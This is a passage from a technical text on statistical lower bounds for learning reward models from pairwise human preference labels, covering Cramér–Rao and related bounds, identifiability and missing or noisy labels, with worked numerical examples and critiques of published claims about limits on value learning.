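The labels on A–C do not reduce precision elsewhere, and they improve the estimate of A minus B as much as 50 more labels on A–B would, because they allow A and B to be compared indirectly through C. Without comparing A and C directly, the developer would need 400 extra labels rather than 100 to reach 0.16 for A minus C. The choice of pairs can therefore affect the bound as much as the number of labels does.

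### How shared features link separate comparisons

RLHF data sets are much sparser than this triangle. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists HH-RLHF, a data set on helpful and harmless answers, with 160,000 comparisons of 320,000 items. At those figures, each response appears in only one comparison, so the graph consists of 160,000 separate pairs with one label each. If every response had its own unrelated reward, the standard error of each reward difference would be at least 2.

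Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers from language models, is at the other extreme, with 136,000 comparisons of 53 models. If the votes were spread evenly over all 1,378 pairs and the models were about equally good, each pair would have about 99 votes. With only these direct votes, the standard error of the difference between two models could be no smaller than 0.20. Indirect comparisons through the other 51 models lower that minimum to 0.04.

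In data like HH-RLHF, shared features have to link groups of options that are never compared with each other. Li and Xu give an example with two features and four options. Option 1 has neither feature, option 2 has both, option 3 has only the second, and option 4 has only the first. Annotators compare 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, so the graph has two components. The feature differences are (−1, −1) and (−1, 1), up to sign. With 100 near-even labels on each pair, J has 50 in both diagonal entries and zeros elsewhere.

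Each weight then has a standard error of at least 0.14. Options 2 and 3 differ only in the first feature, so the same limit applies to their reward difference, although nobody compared them and no chain of comparisons links them. Two hundred direct labels on options 2 and 3 would give the same precision. This result depends on the two features accounting for all of the reward. If something else about option 3 also affected its reward, the labels could not separate that effect from those of the features.

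An analyst may want to include both a separate reward for each item and weights on features. Yan (2025), in *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates*, shows which weights remain identifiable. The weight on a fixed property of an item, such as a response's length, is not identifiable, because any effect of length could equally be part of that item's own reward. A weight can be identifiable if it applies to a property of the comparison, such as which response the annotator saw first, and that property varies in a way that the items themselves do not explain.

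### Getting a bound from a singular matrix

A singular J has no inverse, so the formula cᵀJ⁻¹c can't be applied directly. One option is to fix a normalization. In the first design for A, B and C, with labels on A–B and B–C only, setting r(C) = 0 removes the row and column for C. The remaining two-by-two matrix is invertible, and its inverse gives variances of 0.08 for A and 0.04 for B.

The other option is the Moore–Penrose inverse, J⁺. An eigenvector of J is a direction that J stretches or shrinks without turning, and its eigenvalue is the amount of information in that direction. J⁺ replaces every positive eigenvalue λ with 1/λ and leaves zeros unchanged. In this design the eigenvalues are 0, 25 and 75. The eigenvalue 25 belongs to the direction that raises A and lowers C by the same amount, so the variance of A minus C is at least 2/25 = 0.08, as before.

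Li and Yeh proved that J⁺ is the Cramér–Rao bound under one particular normalization, and that no other normalization that uses the minimum number of constraints gives a smaller sum of variances. For a connected comparison graph, this normalization sets the average reward to zero.

| Normalization | Standard error of A | Standard error of B | Standard error of C | Sum of variances | Standard error of A minus C |
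|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r(C) = 0 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.120 | 0.28 |
| r(B) = 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.080 | 0.28 |
| Average of zero (J⁺) | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.053 | 0.28 |

Only the sum is minimized. The standard error of B, for example, is smaller under the normalization r(B) = 0, which makes it zero by definition. Li and Yeh point out that J⁺ is not in general a lower bound on the whole covariance matrix under other normalizations. J⁺ also does not make the original, unnormalized rewards estimable.

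This can mislead, because J⁺ gives a finite number for every target, including those that the data cannot determine. Suppose annotators give 100 near-even labels on A–B and 100 on C–D, and nothing links the two pairs. The formula √(cᵀJ⁺c) gives a standard error of 0.20 for A minus B, which is correct. For A minus C it gives 0.14, which looks more precise. The 0.14 depends on assuming that the two pairs have the same average reward, and the labels provide no evidence for or against that.

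The check in step 4 prevents this mistake, because the target is identifiable if and only if JJ⁺c = c. For A minus C in this example, c is (1, 0, −1, 0) but JJ⁺c is (½, −½, −½, ½), so no finite bound exists. When the check succeeds, every normalization gives the same answer as J⁺. Li and Xu state the general Cramér–Rao bound for feature-based rewards in this form.

### A reward model with 4,096 features

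Liu and colleagues list how many features various language models supply to a linear reward. LLaMA 7B and Mistral 7B, two older open-weight models, each supply 4,096. Suppose a developer collects 100,000 labels, annotators are close to evenly split on every pair, and the linear model is correct. The Cramér–Rao bound then limits how accurately the fitted model can predict the log-odds of the annotators' choices.

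For a compared pair with feature difference x, the variance of the predicted log-odds is at least xᵀJ⁻¹x. The average of this quantity over all n labels has a simple form. The number xᵀJ⁻¹x equals the trace of J⁻¹xxᵀ, where the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If p(1 − p) is the same for every label, the matrices xxᵀ add up to J/(p(1 − p)). The sum over labels is therefore the trace of the k-by-k identity matrix divided by p(1 − p), and the average is

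k / (n·p(1 − p)).

With k = 4,096, n = 100,000 and p(1 − p) = 0.25, k/[np(1 − p)] is 0.164. Its square root, 0.40, is the lowest possible root-mean-square error of the predicted log-odds over the compared pairs. An error of 0.40 moves a predicted choice probability of 50% to about 60% or 40%.

There are about 24 labels per feature (n/k), so the average prediction is as precise as if 24 annotators had answered that exact question, with no other data. Lowering the error to 0.10 would take about 1.6 million labels.

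Even splits are the best case. If the choice probabilities vary, the sum of p(1 − p)·xᵀJ⁻¹x over all labels is still k. Since p(1 − p) is at most 0.25, the average variance is at least 4k/n, so 0.40 remains a lower bound. If every choice were split 90 to 10, the bound would rise to 0.67.

Several other assumptions matter more:

- The features must be fixed in advance. A network that learns its features from the same labels needs a separate analysis.
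- The labels must be independent, which fails if, for example, one careless annotator supplied thousands of them.
- J must have full rank. If the compared pairs vary in only 1,000 independent directions, k becomes 1,000 and the floor falls to 0.20, but predictions outside those directions have no finite bound.
- The estimator must be unbiased. Developers usually penalize large weights, which introduces bias and can bring the error below the floor.

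The figure is also an average over compared pairs. Li and Xu illustrate how uneven the errors can be with a design in which one question is asked once and another many times, and the two feature differences are at right angles. The prediction for the first question rests on a single label, however many labels the second receives. Predictions for new pairs drawn from the same source have an average variance of at least 4k/n, and the variance can be much larger for a response unlike any in the data.

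### When the number of items or features is large

The classical result that maximum likelihood approaches the Cramér–Rao bound assumes that the number of parameters stays fixed as the number of labels grows. In practice, the number of parameters grows too. Researchers have recently studied how close the actual error stays to the bound when both grow.

For separate items, Han and colleagues proved a result that covers every pair in a large graph at once. Let m be the number of items, R the effective resistance between two of them, and λ the smallest eigenvalue of J apart from the zero that every comparison graph has. If the rewards stay within a fixed range and λ grows faster than (log m)², then with high probability the error of each estimated difference is at most a constant times

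√(R·log m) + (log m)²/λ.

Without the logarithm, √(R·log m) is the Cramér–Rao standard error. The other term comes from the curvature of the likelihood and depends on the weakest part of the whole graph, so it can be the larger term even for a pair about which the comparisons provide plenty of information.

For example, in a design with two hub items, annotators compare each hub L times with each of many other items, but never with the other hub. Every added item provides another indirect comparison between the hubs, so the Cramér–Rao limit on their difference shrinks towards zero. But every added item also has an unknown reward, which the model must estimate from only 2L labels, and the term (log m)²/λ does not shrink unless L grows. Han and colleagues show that their bound is tight up to logarithmic factors for designs like this one. Reporting only the Cramér–Rao limit for the hubs could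 therefore be far too optimistic.

They also show that the usual confidence intervals work for a chosen difference if λ²R grows faster than (log m)⁴, because its error then becomes normally distributed with variance R. The condition applies to one pair at a time, so it may hold for some differences in a data set and fail for others. Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama (2019) had found earlier, in *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, that resistance also governs the best achievable error when annotators compare each linked pair many times. Their algorithm's error matches their lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

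Yan found a related bias when the model includes both item rewards and comparison features. As the number of items grows with a fixed number of labels per pair, the bias in the estimated feature weights does not vanish relative to their standard error. A confidence interval based on J alone is therefore centred in the wrong place, and Yan derived a correction.

For rewards linear in features, a finite maximum likelihood estimate may not exist. If some combination of weights predicts every recorded answer correctly, scaling it up always raises the likelihood, so the fitted weights grow without bound. J does not reflect this, because it depends on the comparisons and the true probabilities rather than on the annotators' actual answers. The same can happen when each item has its own reward, even if the comparison graph is connected, for example when one item wins all its comparisons.

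Li and Xu proved that a finite estimate exists with high probability once the number of labels exceeds roughly k^1.5. Their guarantee that the error in the weights is within modest factors of the best achievable requires between k^1.5 and k² labels, depending on how evenly the information is spread. These thresholds leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

In simulations with 50 features, most data sets of up to about 150 labels had no finite estimate. The error nearly matched the Cramér–Rao bound only with about 1,650 labels or more. Another simulation generated answers to a real survey on choosing flights, using a model with 24 weights. With 192 labels, the estimate was almost always finite, but its error was still well above the bound.

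With 4,096 features, k^1.5 is about 262,000 and k² is about 17 million, so the developer's 100,000 labels are fewer than either. The floor of 0.40 still holds for unbiased estimates, but these theorems do not guarantee that an unpenalized fit comes near it.

### Finding the directions with little information

J is rarely exactly singular in real data with many features. More often, it has a few eigenvalues close to zero, so the standard errors are very large in some directions while most predictions look precise.

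Suppose a reward model uses two measures of length, the number of words and the number of characters. Both feature differences have mean zero and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.999. With 10,000 near-even labels, J has eigenvalues of about 5,000 and 2.5. The standard error is at least 0.02 for the sum of the two weights and at least 0.89 for their difference. Predictions are therefore precise for ordinary pairs, in which the response with more words also has more characters, but imprecise for pairs in which one response uses fewer, longer words.

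To find such problems, the analyst can put the features on a common scale, calculate the eigenvalues of J and inspect the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. Each of these eigenvectors is a combination of weights that the labels barely constrain. The standard error along an eigenvector of length 1 with eigenvalue λ is at least 1/√λ, so an eigenvalue of 0.0001 means a standard error of at least 100.

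Rounding error makes the numerical results harder to interpret. An eigenvalue that should be exactly zero may come out as 10⁻¹², which gives a standard error of a million. Software for the Moore–Penrose inverse avoids this by treating every eigenvalue below some cutoff as zero. But if the cutoff is too high, the software also discards small eigenvalues that are truly nonzero, and the reported standard error in those directions drops from very large to zero. An analyst should therefore list the discarded eigenvalues and check that JJ⁺c = c for each target.

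In a comparison graph, small eigenvalues often come from groups of items with few comparisons between them. If only 10 near-even labels link two groups, their total weight is 2.5, and the estimated difference between an item in one group and an item in the other has a standard error of at least 0.63. Adding more labels within the groups does not lower that limit.

The survey by Fang and colleagues measures how well a comparison graph is connected, using an eigenvalue scaled so that zero means a disconnected graph. The value was 0.053 for 1,103 professional tennis players and 0.532 for contests among 52 vervet monkeys. The tennis data contain more than ten times as many comparisons, but players meet only opponents from their own period, so comparing players from distant eras depends on long chains of matches.

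## Choosing a bound that covers biased estimators and small samples

The textbook Cramér–Rao bound applies to unbiased estimators, but no estimator of log-odds is unbiased. Suppose n annotators each choose A with probability p, and T is any estimator of the reward difference d.

1. The average of T is a sum, over all possible sequences of labels, of its value times the sequence's probability. This sum is a polynomial in p.
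2. The target, log(p / (1 − p)), goes to infinity as p approaches 1. A polynomial stays finite, so the two cannot be equal for every p.

No estimator of d from a fixed number of labels is unbiased, even when d is limited to a known range, because the log-odds curve is not a polynomial on any interval. Developers also usually add penalties to the likelihood, which bias the estimates and are hard to avoid with small samples. With 20 labels and d = 3, all the labels favor A 38% of the time, and maximum likelihood then has no finite estimate.

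Five other bounds cover some or all biased estimators. Several limit the mean squared error (the variance plus the squared bias). One uses a prior, a probability distribution that describes which parameter values are plausible before the data arrive.

| Bound | Estimators covered | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Cramér–Rao with bias | Those whose average is a known function of the parameter | Variance at one parameter value |
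| Van Trees | All | Mean squared error, averaged over a prior |
| Local asymptotic minimax | All | Largest mean squared error near one parameter value, in very large samples |
| Chapman–Robbins | Those whose average is known at two parameter values | Variance at one of these values |
| Fano | All | Probability of choosing the wrong hypothesis from a finite list |

### When the bias is known

Let g(θ) be the estimator's average when the true parameter is θ. Gassiat and Stoltz (2024), in *The van Trees inequality in the spirit of Hájek and Le Cam*, give the Cramér–Rao bound for biased estimators, which for n independent labels is

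Var(T) ≥ g′(θ)² / (n·I(θ)).

The proof is the same as before, except that E(T·s) equals g′(θ) instead of 1. The model must still be smooth, and the information must be positive. Adding the squared bias, (g(θ) − θ)², to the variance bound gives a bound on the mean squared error.

Suppose a developer has 20 labels on one pair and estimates d by maximizing the log-likelihood minus a penalty of d²/2. At d = 0, the average estimate rises by 0.858 for each unit of d. The variance is therefore at least 0.858²/5 = 0.147, which is also about the actual variance. This is below the textbook bound of 1/5 = 0.20. At d = 3, however, the average estimate is only 1.84, and the mean squared error is about 1.4, compared with a textbook bound of 1.1.

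For a complicated reward model, the developer can estimate g′ by simulating labels from two slightly different reward functions, refitting the model many times and comparing the average estimates. The resulting bound applies only to that fitting method, because g depends on the method.

### Averaging over a prior

The van Trees inequality covers every estimator, biased or not, by averaging the error over a prior with density q:

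average mean squared error ≥ 1 / (n·Ī + I_q),

where Ī is the average of I(θ) over the prior and I_q = ∫ q′(θ)²/q(θ) dθ is the information in the prior itself. For a normal prior with variance v, I_q = 1/v. The prior density must be smooth and fall to zero at any finite endpoint of its range, and the label probabilities must vary smoothly with θ. If the target is a function ψ(θ), the squared average of ψ′ replaces the 1 in the numerator.

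For 20 labels on one pair and a standard normal prior on d:

1. The prior has variance 1, so I_q = 1.
2. The average of p(1 − p) over the prior is 0.2066, so the labels carry 20 × 0.2066 = 4.13 on average.
3. The average mean squared error is at least 1/(4.13 + 1) = 0.195.

The square root is 0.44. Without labels, guessing d = 0 has a mean squared error of 1, so the prior is about as informative as five labels. The penalized estimator above has an average mean squared error of about 0.20 under this prior, so no other method could do much better.

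Randomness in training does not exempt an estimator from the bound, because random numbers that are independent of the data leave the Fisher information unchanged. *Rarity Determines Minimax Rates of Semantic Entropy From Weak Pairwise Judgments* (2026) notes this when applying the inequality to noisy judgments.

The error at a particular d can be lower than 0.195, as it is for the penalized estimator at d = 0. But the largest error over a range is never below the average, so the inequality also limits the worst case. Suppose the developer knows only that d lies between −1 and 1. With 20 labels the information is at most 5, and the classical inequality with its best prior gives a worst-case error of at least 1/(5 + π²) = 0.067. *The augmented van Trees inequality* (Young, 2026) proves a version that allows priors with weight at the endpoints, where the hardest cases usually lie, and this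 raises the bound to 1/(√5 + 1)² = 0.095. With 400 labels the classical bound is higher, at 0.0091 compared with 0.0083.

With several parameters, (J̄ + P)⁻¹ replaces the matrix J⁻¹ in the Cramér–Rao bound, where J̄ is the average of J over the prior and P is the prior's information matrix. J̄ need not be invertible. If the weights have independent normal priors with equal variance, the bound equals the prior variance in any direction about which the labels carry no information, however many labels there are.

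This extends the earlier result for 4,096 features and 100,000 labels to penalized fits. Suppose the feature differences have equal length and vary equally in all directions, and the prior gives every compared pair a standard normal reward difference. With 24.4 labels per feature, the average squared error of the predicted log-odds is at least 1/(24.4 × 0.2066 + 1) = 0.165. The root-mean-square error is therefore at least 0.41, close to the bound of 0.40 for unbiased estimators. The two bounds are close because the prior adds information but also includes lopsided pairs, whose labels are less informative than those of evenly split pairs.

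### Large samples without unbiasedness

An estimator that ignores the data can be exactly right at a single parameter value, so Jaroslav Hájek and Lucien Le Cam considered the worst case in a small neighborhood. Their local asymptotic minimax theorem concerns the largest value of

n × mean squared error

over all parameters within h/√n of θ₀. As n goes to infinity, and then h does too, the limit of this quantity is at least 1/I(θ₀) for every sequence of estimators. For a weighted sum cᵀθ, the limit is at least cᵀI(θ₀)⁻¹c.

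The theorem justifies using the inverse Fisher information as a large-sample benchmark even for biased estimators. Gassiat and Stoltz prove a version that requires the label probabilities to vary smoothly near θ₀ and the information to be continuous. They also show that the limit is infinite in a direction with zero information. *Generalized van Trees inequality* (2024) extends such results to targets that are not smooth, such as the reward of the best response, which has a kink where two responses tie.

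The theorem does not specify how large n must be. *Instance-optimal stochastic convex optimization* (Jiang and Pananjady, 2026) constructs a problem with only two unknowns in which a standard method needs about a million samples before its errors begin to resemble the predicted normal distribution. Much of that delay is due to the method, since the paper's own algorithm comes within a constant factor of the benchmark at sample sizes where the standard one still does badly. A large-sample figure therefore needs to be checked by simulation at the actual number of labels.

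### Telling separate hypotheses apart

If d can only be 0 or 1, the likelihood has no derivative with respect to d and the Fisher information is undefined. John Hammersley in 1950, and Douglas Chapman and Herbert Robbins in 1951, found a bound that compares two parameter values directly:

Var(T) ≥ (g(θ′) − g(θ))² / χ²,

where Var(T) is the variance at θ, and χ² is the average at θ of (f(y; θ′)/f(y; θ) − 1)². The analyst can choose whichever θ′ gives the highest bound. If the model is smooth, letting θ′ approach θ gives the Cramér–Rao bound again.

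For n labels and θ = 0, χ² equals (1 + (2p′ − 1)²)ⁿ − 1, where p′ is the choice probability at θ′. With 20 labels and θ′ = 1, χ² is 47. An estimator that is right on average at both θ = 0 and θ = 1 therefore has a variance of at least 1/47 = 0.021 at θ = 0.

The same formula shows the problem with unbiased estimates of log-odds. With 20 labels, χ² can never exceed 2²⁰ − 1, but θ′ can be arbitrarily large. Requiring the estimator to be unbiased at every d would therefore make the bound infinite, whereas the textbook formula gives 0.20.

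Fano's inequality applies to longer lists of hypotheses. If M hypotheses are equally likely, then for any method

probability of error ≥ 1 − (I + log 2) / log M,

where I is the mutual information, the average amount by which the data reduce uncertainty about the hypothesis. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, show what this means for yes-or-no data. Each answer carries at most one bit, so keeping the error probability below δ takes at least (1 − δ)·log₂M − 1 answers.

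Ten responses have about 3.6 million possible rankings. Finding the right one with 95% probability takes at least 20 labels, even if annotators never make mistakes. If annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model and no two rewards differ by more than 1, each label carries at most 0.16 bits, and the minimum rises to 124 labels. This holds even if the developer chooses each comparison based on earlier answers.

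Fano's inequality also works for continuous parameters. The analyst picks a finite set of well-separated parameter values that produce similar data. A sufficiently accurate estimate would identify which value produced the data, so a lower bound on the probability of misidentifying it implies a lower bound on estimation error.

### Three kinds of limit

A published limit on value learning may concern any of three things:

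- **Sampling error.** The variance shrinks roughly as 1/n, so more labels of the same kind reduce it.
- **An identification gap.** No number of labels of the same kind closes it. A wrong model of human choice can also leave an error that more data do not remove.
- **The capacity of the feedback channel.** Each answer carries a limited amount of information, and less if the annotator is inattentive. This limits the speed of learning, but the amounts can add up over repeated answers about the same target.

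One can tell them apart by calculating how the limit would change if the developer collected ten times as many independent answers about the same target.

### A sufficient number presented as a necessary one

The forum post *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* argues that people's values can be learned only because evolution compressed human motivation into a few channels. Its main evidence is a calculation that learning values with 1,000 dimensions would take at least 20 billion demonstrations, about 200 times as many as learning values with ten dimensions.

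The calculation uses a theorem from Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, who studied how to learn a task from an expert's behavior when the reward is a weighted sum of k known features. Their method succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of demonstrations m satisfies

m ≥ (2k / (ε(1 − γ))²) · log(2k/δ),

where ε is the allowed loss in performance and γ is the discount factor. With k = 1,000, ε = 0.1, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 21 billion.

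This number is sufficient, as the theorem quoted in the post's footnote states ("it suffices that"), but the post's main text calls it "necessary". Guarantees of this kind are often loose even in simple problems. For example, Hoeffding's inequality gives 738 as the number of labels that guarantees an estimate of a choice probability to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, but about 385 are enough. The theorem doesn't establish whether a million demonstrations, or a thousand, would be enough for the 1,000 features.

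Abbeel and Ng guarantee that the learned policy performs nearly as well as the expert, but they note that the method may never recover the expert's reward function.

Showing how many demonstrations are necessary requires a lower bound on the error. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) uses Fano's inequality to prove one for a reward with k features. For any method, every small neighborhood contains an expert for which the squared error is at least a constant times βk/n with probability at least one half, where n is the number of demonstrations and β measures the randomness of the expert's actions. The error is weighted by how strongly each combination of features affects behavior. In deterministic environments where the model is correct, the paper's algorithm matches this rate up to logarithmic factors.

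The lower bound supports the direction of the post's argument, since learning 1,000 features requires about 100 times as many demonstrations as learning 10 for the same total error. It does not support the figure of 20 billion, or the conclusion that "we are doomed" if learning takes that many. The post's author acknowledged this, writing "Confident in the direction, not confident in the numbers" after a few hours of work.

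The number of dimensions in human values is a separate question. One commenter cited research in which a single direction inside a language model controls broadly good or bad behavior. Another replied that such a direction relies on what the model has already learned about goodness, just as a direction for "elephant" would not explain elephants to someone who had never heard of them. k counts the unknowns that remain once the features are given, so it can be small for a model that has already learned the relevant concepts and much larger for one that has to learn them from the same demonstrations.

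### Permanent limits from human feedback

Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, models feedback as a channel in which a person's true target first becomes an internal judgment and then an observable signal. The average capacity C limits how much information the signal carries about the target. Suppose the target is equally likely to be any of M possibilities, each with its own suitable action. Choosing an action suited to another target costs at least L. By Fano's inequality, the expected loss is then at least

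L · (1 − (C + log 2) / log M).

With 1,024 targets and a capacity of 3 bits, this comes to 0.6L. The formula does not include the number of labels, and Cao concludes that more labels alone cannot overcome the limit.

That conclusion holds because, in the model, each sample comes with a new target and the learner gets only one signal about it. If the developer instead collected m independent signals about the same target, the signals could carry up to m·C in total. In the example, three signals could carry 9 bits, and the lower bound would fall to zero.

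Cao's limit is therefore relevant when each conversation has its own hidden goal that other conversations do not reveal. It does not apply to a stable reward function that many labels share. A permanent limit could still arise for a single target if a person's answers all came from one fixed, incomplete judgment, because asking again would reveal nothing beyond that judgment. That would be an identification gap, however, and Cao assumes independent samples. Cao acknowledges that analysts would have to measure the capacity and check the link between targets and losses for each task, and recommends deciding deliberately where to use limited human feedback.

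Rodriguez Dominguez (2026), in *Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck*, claims a permanent minimum error for any system that learns about its task mainly from human signals. The main theorem has three central assumptions:

1. All information about the true target comes through human feedback.
2. With unlimited data, training finds the best possible fit to that feedback.
3. Every such best fit is worse than the true optimum, by at least some positive amount γ.

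The theorem's third assumption already contains its conclusion that the error never falls below γ. The theorem does not establish that human feedback has such a gap. Noise alone need not create one, since one can still learn the reward difference from enough noisy Bradley–Terry labels.

Rodriguez Dominguez gives six further versions of the argument. One assumes that two different true answers produce the same distribution of human responses, which an analyst could check. This is ordinary non-identifiability, and the permanent error does follow. Another is wrong as stated. It claims that any human bias that varies between policies must lower the true value of the chosen policy, but a bias that doubles every policy's value leaves the best policy unchanged.

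The experiments are also weak evidence for a permanent limit. On real preference data, reward models trained on human labels predicted only 35% to 37% of held-out choices with 2,000 training pairs, and 44% to 46% with 16,000. Accuracy rose with more data but stayed below the 50% expected from guessing. On school mathematics problems, a score based on human feedback picked the correct solution 70% of the time. Adding an equally weighted answer check raised this to 98%, but the check used the correct answers, so an improvement was to be expected.

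The practical advice is sounder than the theorem, since only a different kind of evidence can close an identification gap. Rodriguez Dominguez stresses that the limit is conditional and disappears when other sources, such as running a program or looking up a fact, supply the information missing from the human signals.

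## Allowing for what the record leaves out

The calculations for linear rewards assumed that the data set contains every answer and that every answer reflects a judgment. In practice, annotators skip questions or click at random, interfaces force them to choose between responses they consider equal, and developers often store labels without noting who gave them. Some of these gaps only reduce precision, while others bias the estimate or make the target unidentifiable.

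### Two meanings of "observed information"

Statisticians use the term "observed information" in two senses. Bradley Efron and David Hinkley (1978) used it for the curvature of the log-likelihood for the data actually obtained. In work on missing data, it can also mean the Fisher information that remains when some variables go unrecorded, for which "observed-data information" is a clearer name.

Efron and Hinkley recommended basing standard errors on the curvature of the log-likelihood for the observed data, as Friedl and Kauermann (2013) note in *Information Principles in Random Effects Models*. This advice makes no difference in a linear Bradley–Terry model with a complete record, because the curvature then always equals the Fisher information.

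Observed and expected information can differ when some variables are unrecorded. Suppose one label in five is a random click between A and B, and the record doesn't show which labels these are. If an attentive annotator would choose A with probability p, the probability that a label favors A is 0.1 + 0.8p. At p = 0.95, each choice of A adds 0.042 to the curvature of the negative log-likelihood at the true reward difference, and each choice of B subtracts 0.171. The average is 0.012 per label, so the expected curvature from 400 labels is 4.8, with about 56 of them favoring B. If 63 favor B instead, the observed curvature is only 3.3. For a single pair, observed and expected information still agree at the maximum likelihood estimate, but they generally differ there when many pairs share the same reward weights.

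### The missing-information principle

Let y be the recorded data and z the unrecorded variables, such as whether each label was a random click. Together, y and z are the complete data. Let S be the score based on y alone, and S_c the score that could be calculated if z were also known. Three steps relate the information in S to the information in S_c.

1. The probability of the record is f(y; θ) = ∫ f(y, z; θ) dz. Differentiating its logarithm gives S = E(S_c | y), so the recorded score is the complete score averaged over the possible values of z, given y.
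2. A variance always splits into the variance of a conditional average and the average of a conditional variance. Hence Var(S_c) = Var(S) + E(Var(S_c | y)).
3. The variance of a score is Fisher information. Var(S_c) is therefore the complete-data information I_c, and Var(S) is the observed-data information I_obs.

The result is

I_obs = I_c − E(Var(S_c | y)).

The last term, the missing information, measures how uncertain the complete score remains once the record is known. With several parameters, covariance matrices replace the variances, and subtracting the missing information from I_c can leave a singular matrix even if I_c is invertible.

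The lecture notes *The EM Algorithm* trace the principle to Orchard and Woodbury in 1972. Thomas Louis proved a version for individual data sets in 1982. In his version, the curvature of the recorded log-likelihood equals the average complete-data curvature given y, minus Var(S_c | y). The formula therefore gives the curvature that Efron and Hinkley recommended when the record is incomplete.

Analysts often fit such models with the EM algorithm, which Dempster, Laird and Rubin (1977) set out in general form. It alternates between estimating the missing part of the data and refitting the parameters. Friedl and Kauermann warn that when the algorithm finishes, the software automatically supplies an estimate of the complete-data information. Standard errors based on this estimate are too small because it treats the missing data as if they had been observed.

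### One random click in five

Suppose a pair is evenly matched (d = 0) and exactly 20% of its labels are random clicks. If a flag marks the random clicks, the analyst can discard them. Each remaining label carries Fisher information of 0.25, so the average over all labels, including the discarded ones, is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20.

Without flags, the probability of choosing A is 0.1 + 0.8p. It rises by 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20 for each unit of d, and the variance of a label is 0.25. The information is therefore 0.20² / 0.25 = 0.16, which is 0.04 less than with flags.

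The missing-information formula gives the same loss directly. Given a choice of A, the complete score is 0.5 if the label is genuine, which has probability 0.8, and 0 if it is a random click. The score's variance is therefore 0.5² × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.04. A choice of B gives the same variance.

With 400 labels, the lowest possible standard error is 0.100 if there are no random clicks, 0.112 if random clicks are flagged, and 0.125 if they are not. An EM program's complete-data figure would give 0.112 even without flags. If the click rate is unknown, it becomes a nuisance parameter, which can raise the limit but not lower it.

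The loss is much larger for lopsided pairs:

| Probability that an attentive annotator chooses A | Information per label, clicks flagged | Information per label, clicks unflagged | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.200 | 0.160 | 20% |
| 0.75 | 0.150 | 0.107 | 29% |
| 0.90 | 0.072 | 0.035 | 51% |
| 0.95 | 0.038 | 0.012 | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.0079 | 0.0007 | 92% |

At p = 0.95, random clicks account for 71% of the recorded choices of B. An analyst who ignores the random clicks would estimate a reward difference of 1.82 instead of the correct 2.94, because the recorded share of A is 86%.

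Random clicks preserve the order of the responses, because they pull every choice probability towards one half without moving it to the other side. Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026) simulated ranking by pairwise comparison in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* and replaced 30% of the outcomes with random choices. At moderate noise levels, this had little effect on the ranking.

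Developers may not notice how much of the reward signal they have lost. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, corrupted increasing shares of the labels used to train reward models. Corrupting between one-sixth and one-third of the labels halved the reward signal but hardly changed the standard accuracy measure.

### Skipped questions

The effect of skipped questions depends on why people skip them. Data are missing at random if the chance that an entry goes unrecorded depends only on what the record contains. In simplified notation, the condition that Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) give in *Labels or Preferences?* is

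P(R | X, Y) = P(R | X),

where X is everything always recorded, Y is what may be missing, and R is the pattern of recorded and missing entries. If the chance of a skip also depends on Y, the data are missing not at random.

Suppose annotators skip 40% of questions because the responses are long, regardless of how they would have answered. The probability of recording answer y is then P(recorded | x) × f(y | x; θ). The first factor does not involve the rewards, so it drops out of the estimation. Of 400 questions about an evenly matched pair, 240 produce labels, and the lowest possible standard error rises from 0.10 to 0.13.

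Now suppose that people who prefer A skip 20% of the time and people who prefer B skip 60% of the time, perhaps because B is the less polite choice. Annotators still skip 40% of the questions overall, but two-thirds of the recorded labels now favor A. In general, if s_A and s_B are the shares of each group that answer, then

recorded log-odds = d + log(s_A / s_B).

Here the second term is log 2 ≈ 0.69, so the estimate converges to 0.69 instead of zero. More labels only make the wrong value look more certain.

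| Skipping on an evenly matched pair | Information per question | Lowest standard error, 400 questions | Estimate with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 40%, whatever the preference | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0 |
| 20% if A, 60% if B, both rates known | 0.175 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Same, but the analyst ignores the skips | Not applicable | 0.14 (reported) | 0.69 |
| Same, but the rates are unknown | Not applicable | No finite bound | Anywhere from −0.41 to 1.39 |

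If the analyst knows how often people skip when they prefer A and when they prefer B, preference-dependent skipping loses less information than random skipping, because a skip is then evidence that the person preferred B. But the analyst can't determine those rates from the recorded labels. Of 400 questions, about 160 are answered in favor of A, 80 are answered in favor of B, and 160 are skipped. A's true share could be anything from 40%, if everyone who skipped preferred B, to 80%, if they all preferred A.

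Skips that depend only on the size of the reward difference d, not its sign, are less harmful. If everyone shares the same d and skips close pairs more often, regardless of which option they would have chosen, the recorded labels for each pair still have the right log-odds. Ignoring the skips then discards evidence about which pairs are close but causes no bias. This applies to Christiano and colleagues, who left out pairs that annotators could not compare, only if the annotators' difficulty was unrelated to which clip they would have chosen.

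### Choosing which labels to leave out

Missing at random is easiest to guarantee when the analyst decides what goes unrecorded. Dong and colleagues studied a task in which two AI models each guess a numerical label. For every item, the analyst can pay for the true label, pay less for a human judgment of which guess is closer to it, or pay nothing and keep only the guesses. The true label also shows which guess is closer, so each more expensive record contains everything in the cheaper ones. The analyst chooses among these options using only the item's features and the guesses, so the unrecorded data are missing at random by design.

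Dong and colleagues derived the counterpart of the Cramér–Rao bound for this mixture without assuming a particular form for the data distribution. Their estimator reaches the bound in large samples.

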